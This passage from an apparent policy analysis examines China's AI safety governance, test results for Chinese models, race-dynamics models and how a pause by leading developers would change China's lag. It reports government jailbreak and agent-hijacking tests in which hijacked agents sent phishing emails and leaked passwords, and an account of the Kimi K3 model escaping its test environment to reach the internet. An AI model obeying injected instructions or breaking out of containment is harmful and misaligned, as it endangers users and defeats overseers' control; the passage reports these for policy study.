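However, Wang announced a general direction rather than a finished law. He promised companies transition periods, and trial zones in each sector where they could make mistakes. He also said China would keep encouraging open AI development until 2030. The reports give no date, compute threshold or penalty, and leave unclear whether companies would have to disclose incidents to the public or only to officials. An earlier document, issued by the Party and the cabinet in October, was no more precise. According to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*, it called for monitoring, risk-warning and emergency-response systems, alongside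 faster work on core AI technology.

### Company commitments and published tests

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed an industry alliance's safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open about risks. Zhipu also joined the international commitments made in Seoul earlier that year. Developers that join those say they will publish thresholds for severe risks and not deploy a model that exceeds them, but nobody can penalise a company for breaking either set of commitments.

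The most detailed Chinese plan for frontier risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI. Their framework, published in July 2025, sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed further or deployed until the risk comes down. The laboratory tested leading Chinese and foreign models for abilities such as hacking, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication, and found that none crossed a red line. These tests cover the right abilities, but the laboratory is not one of China's frontier AI companies and cannot make DeepSeek or Moonshot follow its framework.

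The companies publish much less. DeepSeek included safety tests in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 and rated the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to that of an OpenAI model from 2024. The tests mainly counted harmful answers and did not establish how much R1 could help someone carry out an attack. Moonshot reported no cyber, biology or chemistry tests for Kimi K3.

The state is also developing tests, but for other purposes. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a government-led benchmark aimed at problems such as data leaks and false answers.

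China has no single counterpart to UK AISI or CAISI. In February 2025 several universities, state institutes and laboratories, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents them abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new world AI organisation promoted by China will take over as the country's main channel for international safety work. The association's members have expertise, but it has no known power to examine a company's model before release.

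### How well Chinese safeguards work

CAISI tested the safeguards on DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' passwords, so an easily hijacked agent is dangerous even when its owner is careful.

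These results are over a year old, and CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capabilities but did not repeat these tests. The results also come from a US government body with an interest in finding weaknesses in Chinese models, but Chinese testers found a related problem. According to AI Safety in China, the think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low also evaluated coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

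Little seems to have changed by July 2026, when UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks. Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but no outside evaluator appears to have published a test of how well that worked.

Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment. Frontier Security, an American research company, ran the test on its own using UK AISI's free software (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes the environment as the British government's, which makes it sound as though UK AISI lost control of the model. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, reports that the model found loopholes that gave it internet access. It did not try to break into other companies' systems.

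The escape was therefore milder than the American incidents of the summer, and it is not evidence of how Moonshot runs its own tests. No Chinese developer appears to have published an account of a similar failure in its own laboratory. Either there were none, or the companies did not notice or report them.

### American practice by the same measures

American developers did better on most of these measures, though mainly because of their own choices and state law. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to design a scheme that would let companies give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. GCSP notes that the order rejects compulsory licensing. But California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control and stolen weights.

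| Measure | Chinese developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Government checks before release | Compulsory for public services, mainly on content | Voluntary, mainly on cyber risks |
| Published tests of dangerous abilities | Rare | Usual at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| Duty to report AI incidents | General cybersecurity rules; AI disclosure planned | California now; New York from January 2027, within about 72 hours |
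| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak, 2025 | 94% (DeepSeek) | 8% |
| Future of Life Institute grades, December 2025 | D to D− | C+ to D |

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, the same as Meta and xAI, and Alibaba got a D−. The grades depend heavily on published information, which puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage because they report more to the state and less to the public. No company in either country scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

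The tests of Kimi K3 cannot be used to compare its refusals with those of the American models, which ran without their outer safeguards. A good grade does not guarantee safety, since OpenAI had one of the better grades and its own test agents carried out the July attack. The evidence that Chinese practice is more dangerous is fairly strong for misuse but weak for loss of control, because good documents and refusals are poor evidence that a company can contain its agents.

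### Could domestic rules replace membership?

Some people argue that China does not need to join a regime if its own government will stop dangerous projects. Beijing can act fast. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before what would have been the largest listing in history. In 2026, the planning commission undid the sale of Manus even though the company had moved to Singapore. An American president would face months of litigation over similar orders.

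The power to stop a company helps only if officials recognise the danger and choose to act. Webster thinks the Chinese government can certainly stop companies from releasing model weights, and infers that it did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Announcement 48 may lead to stricter decisions, but it governs exports, and a model can escape from a laboratory in Beijing without being exported.

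Local officials might also protect a successful developer from the central government. During China's campaign against smog in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. AI may be easier to supervise, since only about a dozen companies can sustain heavy pre-training, but each also brings its city prestige and tax revenue.

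Foreign governments have no reliable way to check whether any of this supervision works. The CAC does not publish the results of individual registration tests, and Outlook India notes that China has not proposed independent monitors inside companies. Open weights help a little because anyone can test a published model's safeguards, but they reveal nothing about models that a company uses internally. Outsiders will see even less if more developers follow Alibaba in keeping their best weights private.

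The state's own projects are the hardest case. The registration rules don't cover military or intelligence models that never serve the public, and Beijing would have the strongest reasons to exempt such models from later rules. If China stayed outside a safety regime, it could make these exemptions without telling anyone. Members might want similar exemptions, but the regime could at least require them to declare and negotiate them.

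The invented figures used earlier for loss of control can illustrate how this uncertainty affects the total risk. With a 5% risk from members and 10% from outsiders, the total was 14.5%. If Chinese rules halved the outside risk to 5%, the total would fall to 9.75%, the same as if China had joined. If members instead think there is only a 40% chance that the rules work that well, and that otherwise they achieve nothing, the outside risk they should plan for is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 8%, and the total is 12.6%. In this example, domestic rules reduce the total risk members should plan for by about two-fifths as much as Chinese membership would.

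The 40% figure looks generous for China's current rules. Members could reasonably raise it if the mandatory agent standard covers internal tests as well as products, or if the planning commission makes companies publish their incidents. A detailed report from a Chinese developer about its own agents escaping would be better evidence that supervision works than another year without any reports.

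## Whether exclusion would make China race faster

How strictly Beijing supervises its developers may depend on what the regime's members do. If Chinese leaders saw it as a way to hold their country back, they might put more money and chips into frontier models and exempt the most important projects from safety rules. Both responses would raise p_out, the risk from outsiders' projects. In the invented example used earlier, a partial regime stopped reducing total risk once p_out rose from 10% to about 24%.

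### Three acts that people call exclusion

Members could leave China out of their rules, deny it chips, or announce that they intend to stay ahead. Each changes something different for Beijing, though people often treat the three as one policy.

| Act | What it changes for China | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving China out of the rules | It has no say in the standards, but its developers lose nothing directly | Rival standards and institutions |
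| Denying chips | Its developers have less compute | More Chinese chipmaking, smuggling and renting |
| Declaring the aim of staying ahead | Its leaders learn, or think they learn, what members intend | More spending and secrecy, especially on military uses |

A regime needs only the first act. Members could agree on tests and incident reports for their own developers while selling China the same chips as before. The United States has for years denied China chips and declared that it aims to stay ahead, without any regime. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap, and complained that the Biden administration had done too little to extend the American lead. Amodei's plan includes all three acts, so an angry reply to it doesn't show which one Beijing objects to most.

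### How protection can look like a threat

The argument that exclusion would backfire applies the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. When one state takes a step to protect itself, its rival can't tell whether the step is defensive and prepares for the worst. The first state sees those preparations as proof of hostile intent and does more. Both end up spending more and taking greater risks, even if neither wanted a contest. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* applies this to AI and warns that what one country considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to others.

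Both governments already have fears that could start such a cycle. Bessent attributes AI-based attacks to Chinese models. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacks, putting Chinese infrastructure at serious risk. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), he cited technology from Anthropic and OpenAI.

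The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) also argued in May that exclusion would backfire. It said that rivals have good reason to keep AI beneficial as long as they can manage their competition, but that fully separating American and Chinese AI would make AI development serve their hostility.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) worries that China might do something worse than race faster. He cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage American AI work if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Beijing would be acting before the American advantage became permanent. This danger comes mainly from an overwhelming American lead, so shared safety rules that slowed American developers would, if anything,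 make it less urgent for Beijing to act.

### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

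Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety. To win, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

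s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore takes precautions up to Δ/e, or complete precautions if Δ/e is more than 1. The table applies this to invented figures.

| Situation | Gap, Δ | Enmity, e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Leader declares it will stay ahead, and enmity rises | 0.3 | 0.9 | 67% |
| Chip denial also widens the gap by half | 0.45 | 0.9 | 50% |
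| Chip denial also doubles the gap | 0.6 | 0.9 | 33% |

In this model, denying China chips makes the race safer only if it increases the gap by a larger factor than it increases enmity. Declaring an aim to stay ahead adds enmity without widening the gap. The leader also adds to the danger by cutting its own precautions to stay in front, so exclusion could make American projects riskier even if China never overtook them.

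The most capable developer always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' capabilities minus their precautions, the first state wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is decisiveness, or how reliably a small advantage wins the race. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. States gain more from cutting corners when m is high, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

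Decisiveness also determines whether a race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. With this knowledge, states far apart in capability compete less, but closely matched states cut precautions drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the knowledge makes a race safer overall unless the race is highly decisive. In one simulation with high enmity, it began to make the race more dangerous when the decisiveness parameter, m, reached about 6.

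Their historical cases show that a rival's progress can provoke a race whether it is demonstrated or only claimed. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, and the United States, close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. That same year, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He offered no proof and hoped to discourage the Americans, but the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the Americans had found out that they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had over 1,000. In AI, an exaggerated Chinese claim to have caught up, or a rumour about an unreleased American model, could have the same effect as Khrushchev's boast.

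Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* explains when a wide gap is more dangerous than a close race. In their model, states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safe. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, the follower deploys early because waiting would mean losing. It can be more careful once it has caught up, so a wide gap is more dangerous. If enmity is only moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much chance of winning, the follower deploys the risky technology only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous.

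China is six or seven months behind and has several strong developers, so it looks like a capable follower. If the rivalry is bitter, a regime that put China somewhat further behind could make it more reckless, but one that left it hopelessly behind could make it give up. None of the models includes an estimate of how many months behind China would have to be to give up rather than become more reckless.

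The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues also take each side's capability as given, so they describe how many precautions a state would give up but not whether exclusion would make it spend more. In the basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption and found that both sides take fewer precautions when the loser's tests are dangerous too, because each side's own care then only partly protects it. That version is closer to AI, where a developer in second place could still lose control of a system.

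### Beijing's replies in September 2026

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. The next day the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. On Monday Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Xiang Ligang, one of the Chinese researchers interviewed by the Global Times, objected that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead.

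Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, also reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. That attribution is doubtful, because Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry using almost the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, in response to the American agencies' accusations about distillation.

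The ministry's other statements also respond to measures against Chinese companies. In May 2025, after Washington warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips, the ministry promised "resolute measures" if the United States continued to harm China's interests (Global Times, *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs*, 2025). It later responded to American threats of sanctions over Kimi K3 (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*). In October it opposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). None of these statements concerns safety rules that exclude China.

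China Daily, another state newspaper, objected most clearly to China being left out. It compared the American companies' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The same China Daily article called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone, and welcomed the planned dialogue.

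These replies are good evidence that Beijing resents chip controls and open talk of keeping it behind, but weak evidence that it would race. State media would probably condemn an exclusive regime whatever Beijing planned to do, since condemnation has no downside for Beijing and might discourage members. The published replies contain no threat to speed up frontier research or relax safety rules.

### The Geneva talks of 2024

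American officials had already seen how chip controls affect talks about safety. Four people who attended the first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

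That November, with the chip controls still in force, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. So chip denial seems to have made China less willing to discuss limits on AI development, but it didn't prevent a narrow agreement on use.

The published account of the Geneva talks comes from the American side. A Chinese participant might say that the delegation raised export controls because they mattered most to China, or that the Americans were using safety to avoid discussing the controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that Beijing's obvious question for Washington is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to frontier compute.

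### Self-sufficiency before and after the controls

China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. Its 2015 Made in China 2025 plan covered ten industries, including advanced computing and AI, according to Macao News' *China could win ‘the next industrial revolution,’ US congressional hearing told*. The state set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and has enlarged it twice.

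| Year | Capital of the new fund | American restrictions by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 139 billion yuan | Older limits on military technology |
| 2019 | about 204 billion yuan | Action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan | The 2022 controls and their first extensions |

The second fund was 47% larger than the first. Another 47% increase would have made the third about 300 billion yuan, so only about 44 billion yuan of the third fund, or 13%, is above the earlier trend. This calculation is very rough because it uses three data points, ignores inflation and leaves out local governments and private companies. US action against ZTE and Huawei may also have enlarged the second fund, in which case American pressure had a larger effect than this estimate.

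The controls probably changed companies' behaviour more than the state's plans. Before 2022, a Chinese developer had little reason to choose a Huawei chip over a better one from Nvidia. Afterwards, it had to consider that the US government might cut off its supply at any time. Huawei gained customers and experience that a subsidy alone could hardly have provided. The controls therefore seem to have increased Chinese effort on chips, though by an unknown amount. It is much harder to tell whether they also increased effort on frontier models, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and spending on AI then rose in many countries.

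### Reasons to expect little change

Many specialists think China is not trying to reach AGI as fast as possible. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that Americans see one race while the Chinese see several, and that the Chinese concentrate on putting AI into factories, robots and the rest of the economy. Sullivan agreed that Chinese officials are less preoccupied with AGI. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di, a professor at Renmin University, recommends capturing foreign markets as cheaply as possible, even at a loss.

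Beijing has blocked most of Nvidia's H200s, which supports this view, since a government that wanted the best frontier models as soon as possible would have let the chips in.

Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI. He says that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair" and that China's leading developers complain that they have too little compute. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment adds that they have far less money than American developers. In May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and leading listed Chinese AI companies at around $20 billion.

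Even if Remler is right, exclusion wouldn't necessarily speed China up. Developers who already work as fast as their chips and money allow can't go much faster in response unless the state gives them more of both.

Beijing could do that by moving chips away from applications. If Chinese companies use half of the 2.8 million H100e estimated earlier for research, research gets 1.4 million. If the new rule on renting then removes 1 million from the total, they'd have to use 78% of the remaining 1.8 million to keep research at its old level. That would leave 0.4 million chips for customers instead of 1.4 million, so Beijing would have to give up much of the applications strategy it says it prefers.

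A regime might also leave Chinese developers with less to copy. On Gan's assumption that 81% of a follower's initial progress comes from the leader, a follower that could no longer copy anything would need its own research to be more than five times as productive to keep its speed. Members couldn't stop all copying, but if they stopped enough of it, Chinese progress could slow down even if the government doubled its effort.

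Restraint by members might also reassure Beijing. Armstrong and colleagues' model can be adapted to a regime that holds the leader to complete safety (s = 1) and leaves the follower unconstrained. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the follower needs to cut its safety only to just under 0.7 to overtake, and does so. The chance of disaster falls from 40% to about 30%, because neither side cuts safety as much. Despite the lower risk, the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.35, so a government that cared mainly about winning would refuse.

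The follower in this example knows that the leader has slowed down. Beijing might not believe that the United States had, particularly if members had promised to slow down only as far as their lead allowed. Chinese leaders might then see an American slowdown as a pause to consolidate and a chance to overtake. Outside evaluators at American companies would help if Beijing trusted them, but a regime that excluded China would probably give Beijing no part in choosing them.

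### What the record can show

No one has observed how China reacts when other countries bind themselves to AI safety rules without it. The closest precedent is the US chip controls. In September 2022, three weeks before they began, Sullivan said publicly that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Any Chinese reaction since then could be a response to the lost chips, to that stated aim, or to both.

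Progress is also a poor measure of effort. China's lag didn't clearly shrink after 2022, which could mean that China made no extra effort or that the chip shortage cancelled out a large one.

On present evidence, leaving China out of the rules would probably change its behaviour little if members did nothing else. Denying China chips has very likely strengthened its drive to make its own, and together with talk of permanent superiority it has made Beijing more suspicious of safety proposals. The claim that exclusion would make China race recklessly towards superintelligence rests mainly on theory. Members shouldn't dismiss it, because the theoretical models describe a real incentive and a government with so much control over its companies could change course quickly.

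Several developments would help to separate the two accounts.

| What to watch | If exclusion makes China race | If China follows its own plans |
|---|---|---|
| Use of chips | Beijing moves chips from applications to a few frontier developers | Applications keep their share |
| Imports | Beijing lets in the H200s to speed up training | It keeps favouring Chinese chips |
| Spending | It rises faster in technologies that members restrict than in others | It rises at similar rates in both |
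| Safety rules | Officials delay the agent standard or exempt leading developers | The rules advance on schedule |

A change in any single row would not prove that exclusion had made China race faster. Beijing might admit the H200s because Chinese chips fell short, and officials often miss deadlines for ordinary reasons. Changes in several rows within months of a regime's start would be much stronger evidence.

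In 2027, the November rule on renting chips will partly test how China reacts to being denied chips. To learn how China reacts to being left out of the regime, members would have to adopt safety rules for themselves and leave the chip controls unchanged for a while, so that any Chinese response in that period couldn't be a reaction to new chip restrictions.

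## What happens to China's lag if members slow down

Chinese progress could slow without any decision in Beijing, because it depends partly on American developers' work. Officials often assume it would continue regardless. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On this view, if China is six months behind and America halts, China catches up in six months.

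Amodei's rule that members can slow down by no more than their lead is correct only if the lag equals the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. The two would be equal if Chinese developers kept their present speed. But a leader that has halted produces no new models or methods to copy, so a follower that depends on it should slow down too.

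### A follower that slows as it closes in

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model of catch-up time in November 2026. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a. Diffusion, the spread of capability from the leader by any route, adds a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, G. The follower's speed is therefore

a + δG.

While both developers advance equally fast, the gap and the follower's speed stay the same. Once the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from it each month, and only the follower's own research continues at full strength.

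Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead and each side gains 10 points a month, so the lag is six months. About 2 of the follower's 10 points come from its own research and 8 from diffusion. The leader then halts.

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 points | 10.0 |
| 3 | 35 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 19 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 2.0 |

The follower covers 25 points in the first three months but only 7 in the last three. It takes twelve months to catch up, twice its six-month lag.

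For the general case, let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Gan's solution for the catch-up time is

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing by the lag gives

T* / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

In the example u is 3.9, so the ratio is 4.9 × 1.59 ÷ 3.9, or about 2. If diffusion stopped completely at the halt, the follower would have only its own research and would need lag × (1 + u), or about 29 months. Members couldn't stop diffusion completely, because Chinese developers could keep learning from existing papers and models. The next table applies the formulas to a six-month lag.

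| u | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Catch-up time | Catch-up time if diffusion stopped at the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.4 | 58% | 9 months | 14 months |
| 3.9 | 80% | 12 months | 29 months |
| 15.8 | 94% | 18 months | 101 months |

The first row shows the countdown view, in which China learns nothing from the leaders. The eight years in the last row are hard to believe for a country with several strong developers, which is a reason to doubt very high values of u.

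The delay that members can achieve depends on how long China takes to catch up. If China's lag is fixed at seven months, a two-year halt by members would delay the first dangerous model by seven months. If catching up takes twice as long as the lag, the delay would be about 14 months, assuming the dangerous level lies just beyond the point where members stopped.

### Slowing without stopping

Most proposals would slow the leaders down without halting them. In Gan's model, a leader is never overtaken if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. A slower leader eventually loses its lead, unless it finishes first. Diffusion doesn't change this threshold, because the follower gains less from it as the gap closes and nothing once the gap is gone. In the example, members could slow from 10 points a month to just over 2 and stay ahead.

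Members would still lose some of their time to respond. If they moved at half speed, 5 points a month, the gap would shrink towards 22 points and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to less than 7. If they discovered a serious danger after a long period at half speed, they could then halt for only about half as long as at the start.

Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up AI research. In this model, the leader uses half its compute for capability research at full speed, but needs only about 0.86% to stay ahead. This threshold is so low partly because Gan assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of compute. At 0.5%, the leader would lose its lead after about 20 months.

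### Where the twelve months come from

The twelve-month catch-up time comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group published in August 2026. The group put the American lead at 4–8 months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan assumed a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, then calculated that the follower must get 81% of its progress from diffusion for both to hold. Because the 81% is derived partly from the twelve-month figure, citing it as evidence for that figure would be circular.

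A separate estimate from ChinaTalk puts China 13–14 months behind if it could not follow American developers. If Chinese research without any American help would repeat American progress 13 months later, Chinese developers would reach today's American level in about 13 months even if they learned nothing more from the Americans. They might get there sooner, since they start only six or seven months behind. This supports a catch-up time somewhat longer than the current lag but is hard to reconcile with 29 months.

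The first practical evidence appeared in late November, when *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times reported that Z.ai had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. It reported that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. They would have had little effect on a developer that relied little on American models. But the claims come from unnamed people, and a company that is late has reason to blame someone else. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its own architecture. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime and says that it performs like models three or four times its size, so the delay to GLM-5.5 need not mean that Z.ai's research has stalled.

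### Simulated risks

Gan also simulated how a pause would change the risk of catastrophe. The simulation starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. The chance of disaster each month depends on how capable the models are, how fast they are improving and how much safety research has accumulated. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. A leader that pauses moves its capability researchers' chips to safety research. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

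| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the other's danger | Chance if both continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | not reported |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the middle column, a pause by the leader alone does almost as well as a mutual pause of the same length, because the leader causes most of the danger. When both race, 67 of the 80 percentage points come from the leader's project and 13 from the follower's. The leader's pause reduces these to 19 and 10. A mutual pause is valuable mainly because it can last longer. If the leader pauses alone for more than twelve months, the follower overtakes it.

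That column depends on the assumption that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other country's project, for example by using its superior AI to intervene. Gan calls this a substantive assumption and does not derive it from the model. Without it, the follower completes its own dangerous project whatever the leader does. A pause by the leader alone then lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, and even a 24-month mutual pause leaves it at 79%.

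The assumption is a strong one. An American developer with the world's best AI might be able to protect networks everywhere against an escaped Chinese system. But preventing the escape would mean controlling what happens inside Chinese laboratories, and trying to do that could start a war. The right-hand column is the relevant one for a government that doesn't expect such an intervention.

The follower's own precautions greatly affect the risks in that column. If the follower learned about safety at the leader's normal rate, the leader's twelve-month pause would leave a risk of 62% instead of 94%. If the follower kept its slower programme but also adopted half of what the leader learned, the risk would be 47%. Members who slow down alone therefore gain much more if they share safety research that doesn't help China build stronger models.

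These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The AI Futures Project chose 18 months for the period of rapid progress, and a 75% chance that a full-speed race ends in an AI takeover, "for the sake of example". If the period lasts 36 months, the best pause by the leader alone leaves a 49% risk instead of 29%. Both figures rest on the favourable assumption about who ends the danger. The comparison between scenarios deserves more weight than any single number, though it too changes a lot between the two columns.

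### Rules that slow the leader at the wrong time

The AI Futures Project proposes several ways to slow American developers down. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. A longer-term rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. Companies could also be limited to doing AI research with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Once auditors are ready, the group would prefer a cap on each company's assessed risk, averaging about 1% a month in its example.

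Gan tested versions of these rules against a follower that races.

| Rule for the leader | Risk from the leader's project, ignoring the follower | Total risk with the follower racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 65% | 97% |
| Research only with older models | 68% | 87% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | not reported | 41% |

The cap and the older-models rule reduce the risk from the leader but increase the total risk. Both slow the leader mainly towards the end, when models are most capable. A racing follower can then catch up at the most dangerous capability levels, and its contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the cap and 36 under the older-models rule. A fixed limit on research compute instead spreads the delay over the whole period.

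The AI Futures Project has good reason to prefer late slowdowns, because time is more useful when the danger is greatest and when capable AI can help with safety research. The project would also set the cap at a level the United States could reach while staying ahead of China, and relax it if China sped up. Gan's cap stays the same whatever the follower does, so his result is a stronger argument against ignoring China than against capping risk.

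The increase in total risk also depends on what is assumed to happen after the first country finishes. If both countries continue to the end, the total is 99% with no rule, 99% with the cap and 97% with the older-models rule. The limit on research compute still gives the lowest total of the four, at 86%.

Poor security gives members another reason to slow down early. American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal the system almost immediately. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while improving security as fast as possible could leave the United States with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter. Gan's model can't test this because it treats diffusion as a steady flow and leaves out the theft of a finished AI system.

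The group's last safeguard is that the United States could speed up again if China were about to dominate. Members would have to make that decision early, because in Gan's model a leader that halts for the full twelve months has no lead left when it restarts, although its larger stock of compute lets it pull ahead again.

### Limits on inputs and delayed releases

The AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Parrack of the research group Forethought had described how the United States might pace its developers. ChinaTalk found that nobody had combined such plans with estimates of how much Chinese progress depends on American work, and did so itself for limits on inputs and for delayed releases.

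ChinaTalk expects the American lead to survive limits on inputs partly because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A company that gives up half its compute therefore loses much less than half its progress.

The table tests how far that argument holds, using the Institute for Progress's scale, on which each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months. It shows the eventual lead over China after a cut in American research compute, both if China keeps recovering half of the advantage by following, as it does now, and if it always recovers 6.5 months.

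| American research compute | Advantage from compute | Lead if following wins back half | Lead if following wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| Cut by three-quarters | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |

ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore looks sound for moderate limits. The AI Futures Project's proposal to leave about 5% of compute for capability research is far stricter than the limits in this table. Under that limit, the answer would depend on how quickly Chinese developers slowed down.

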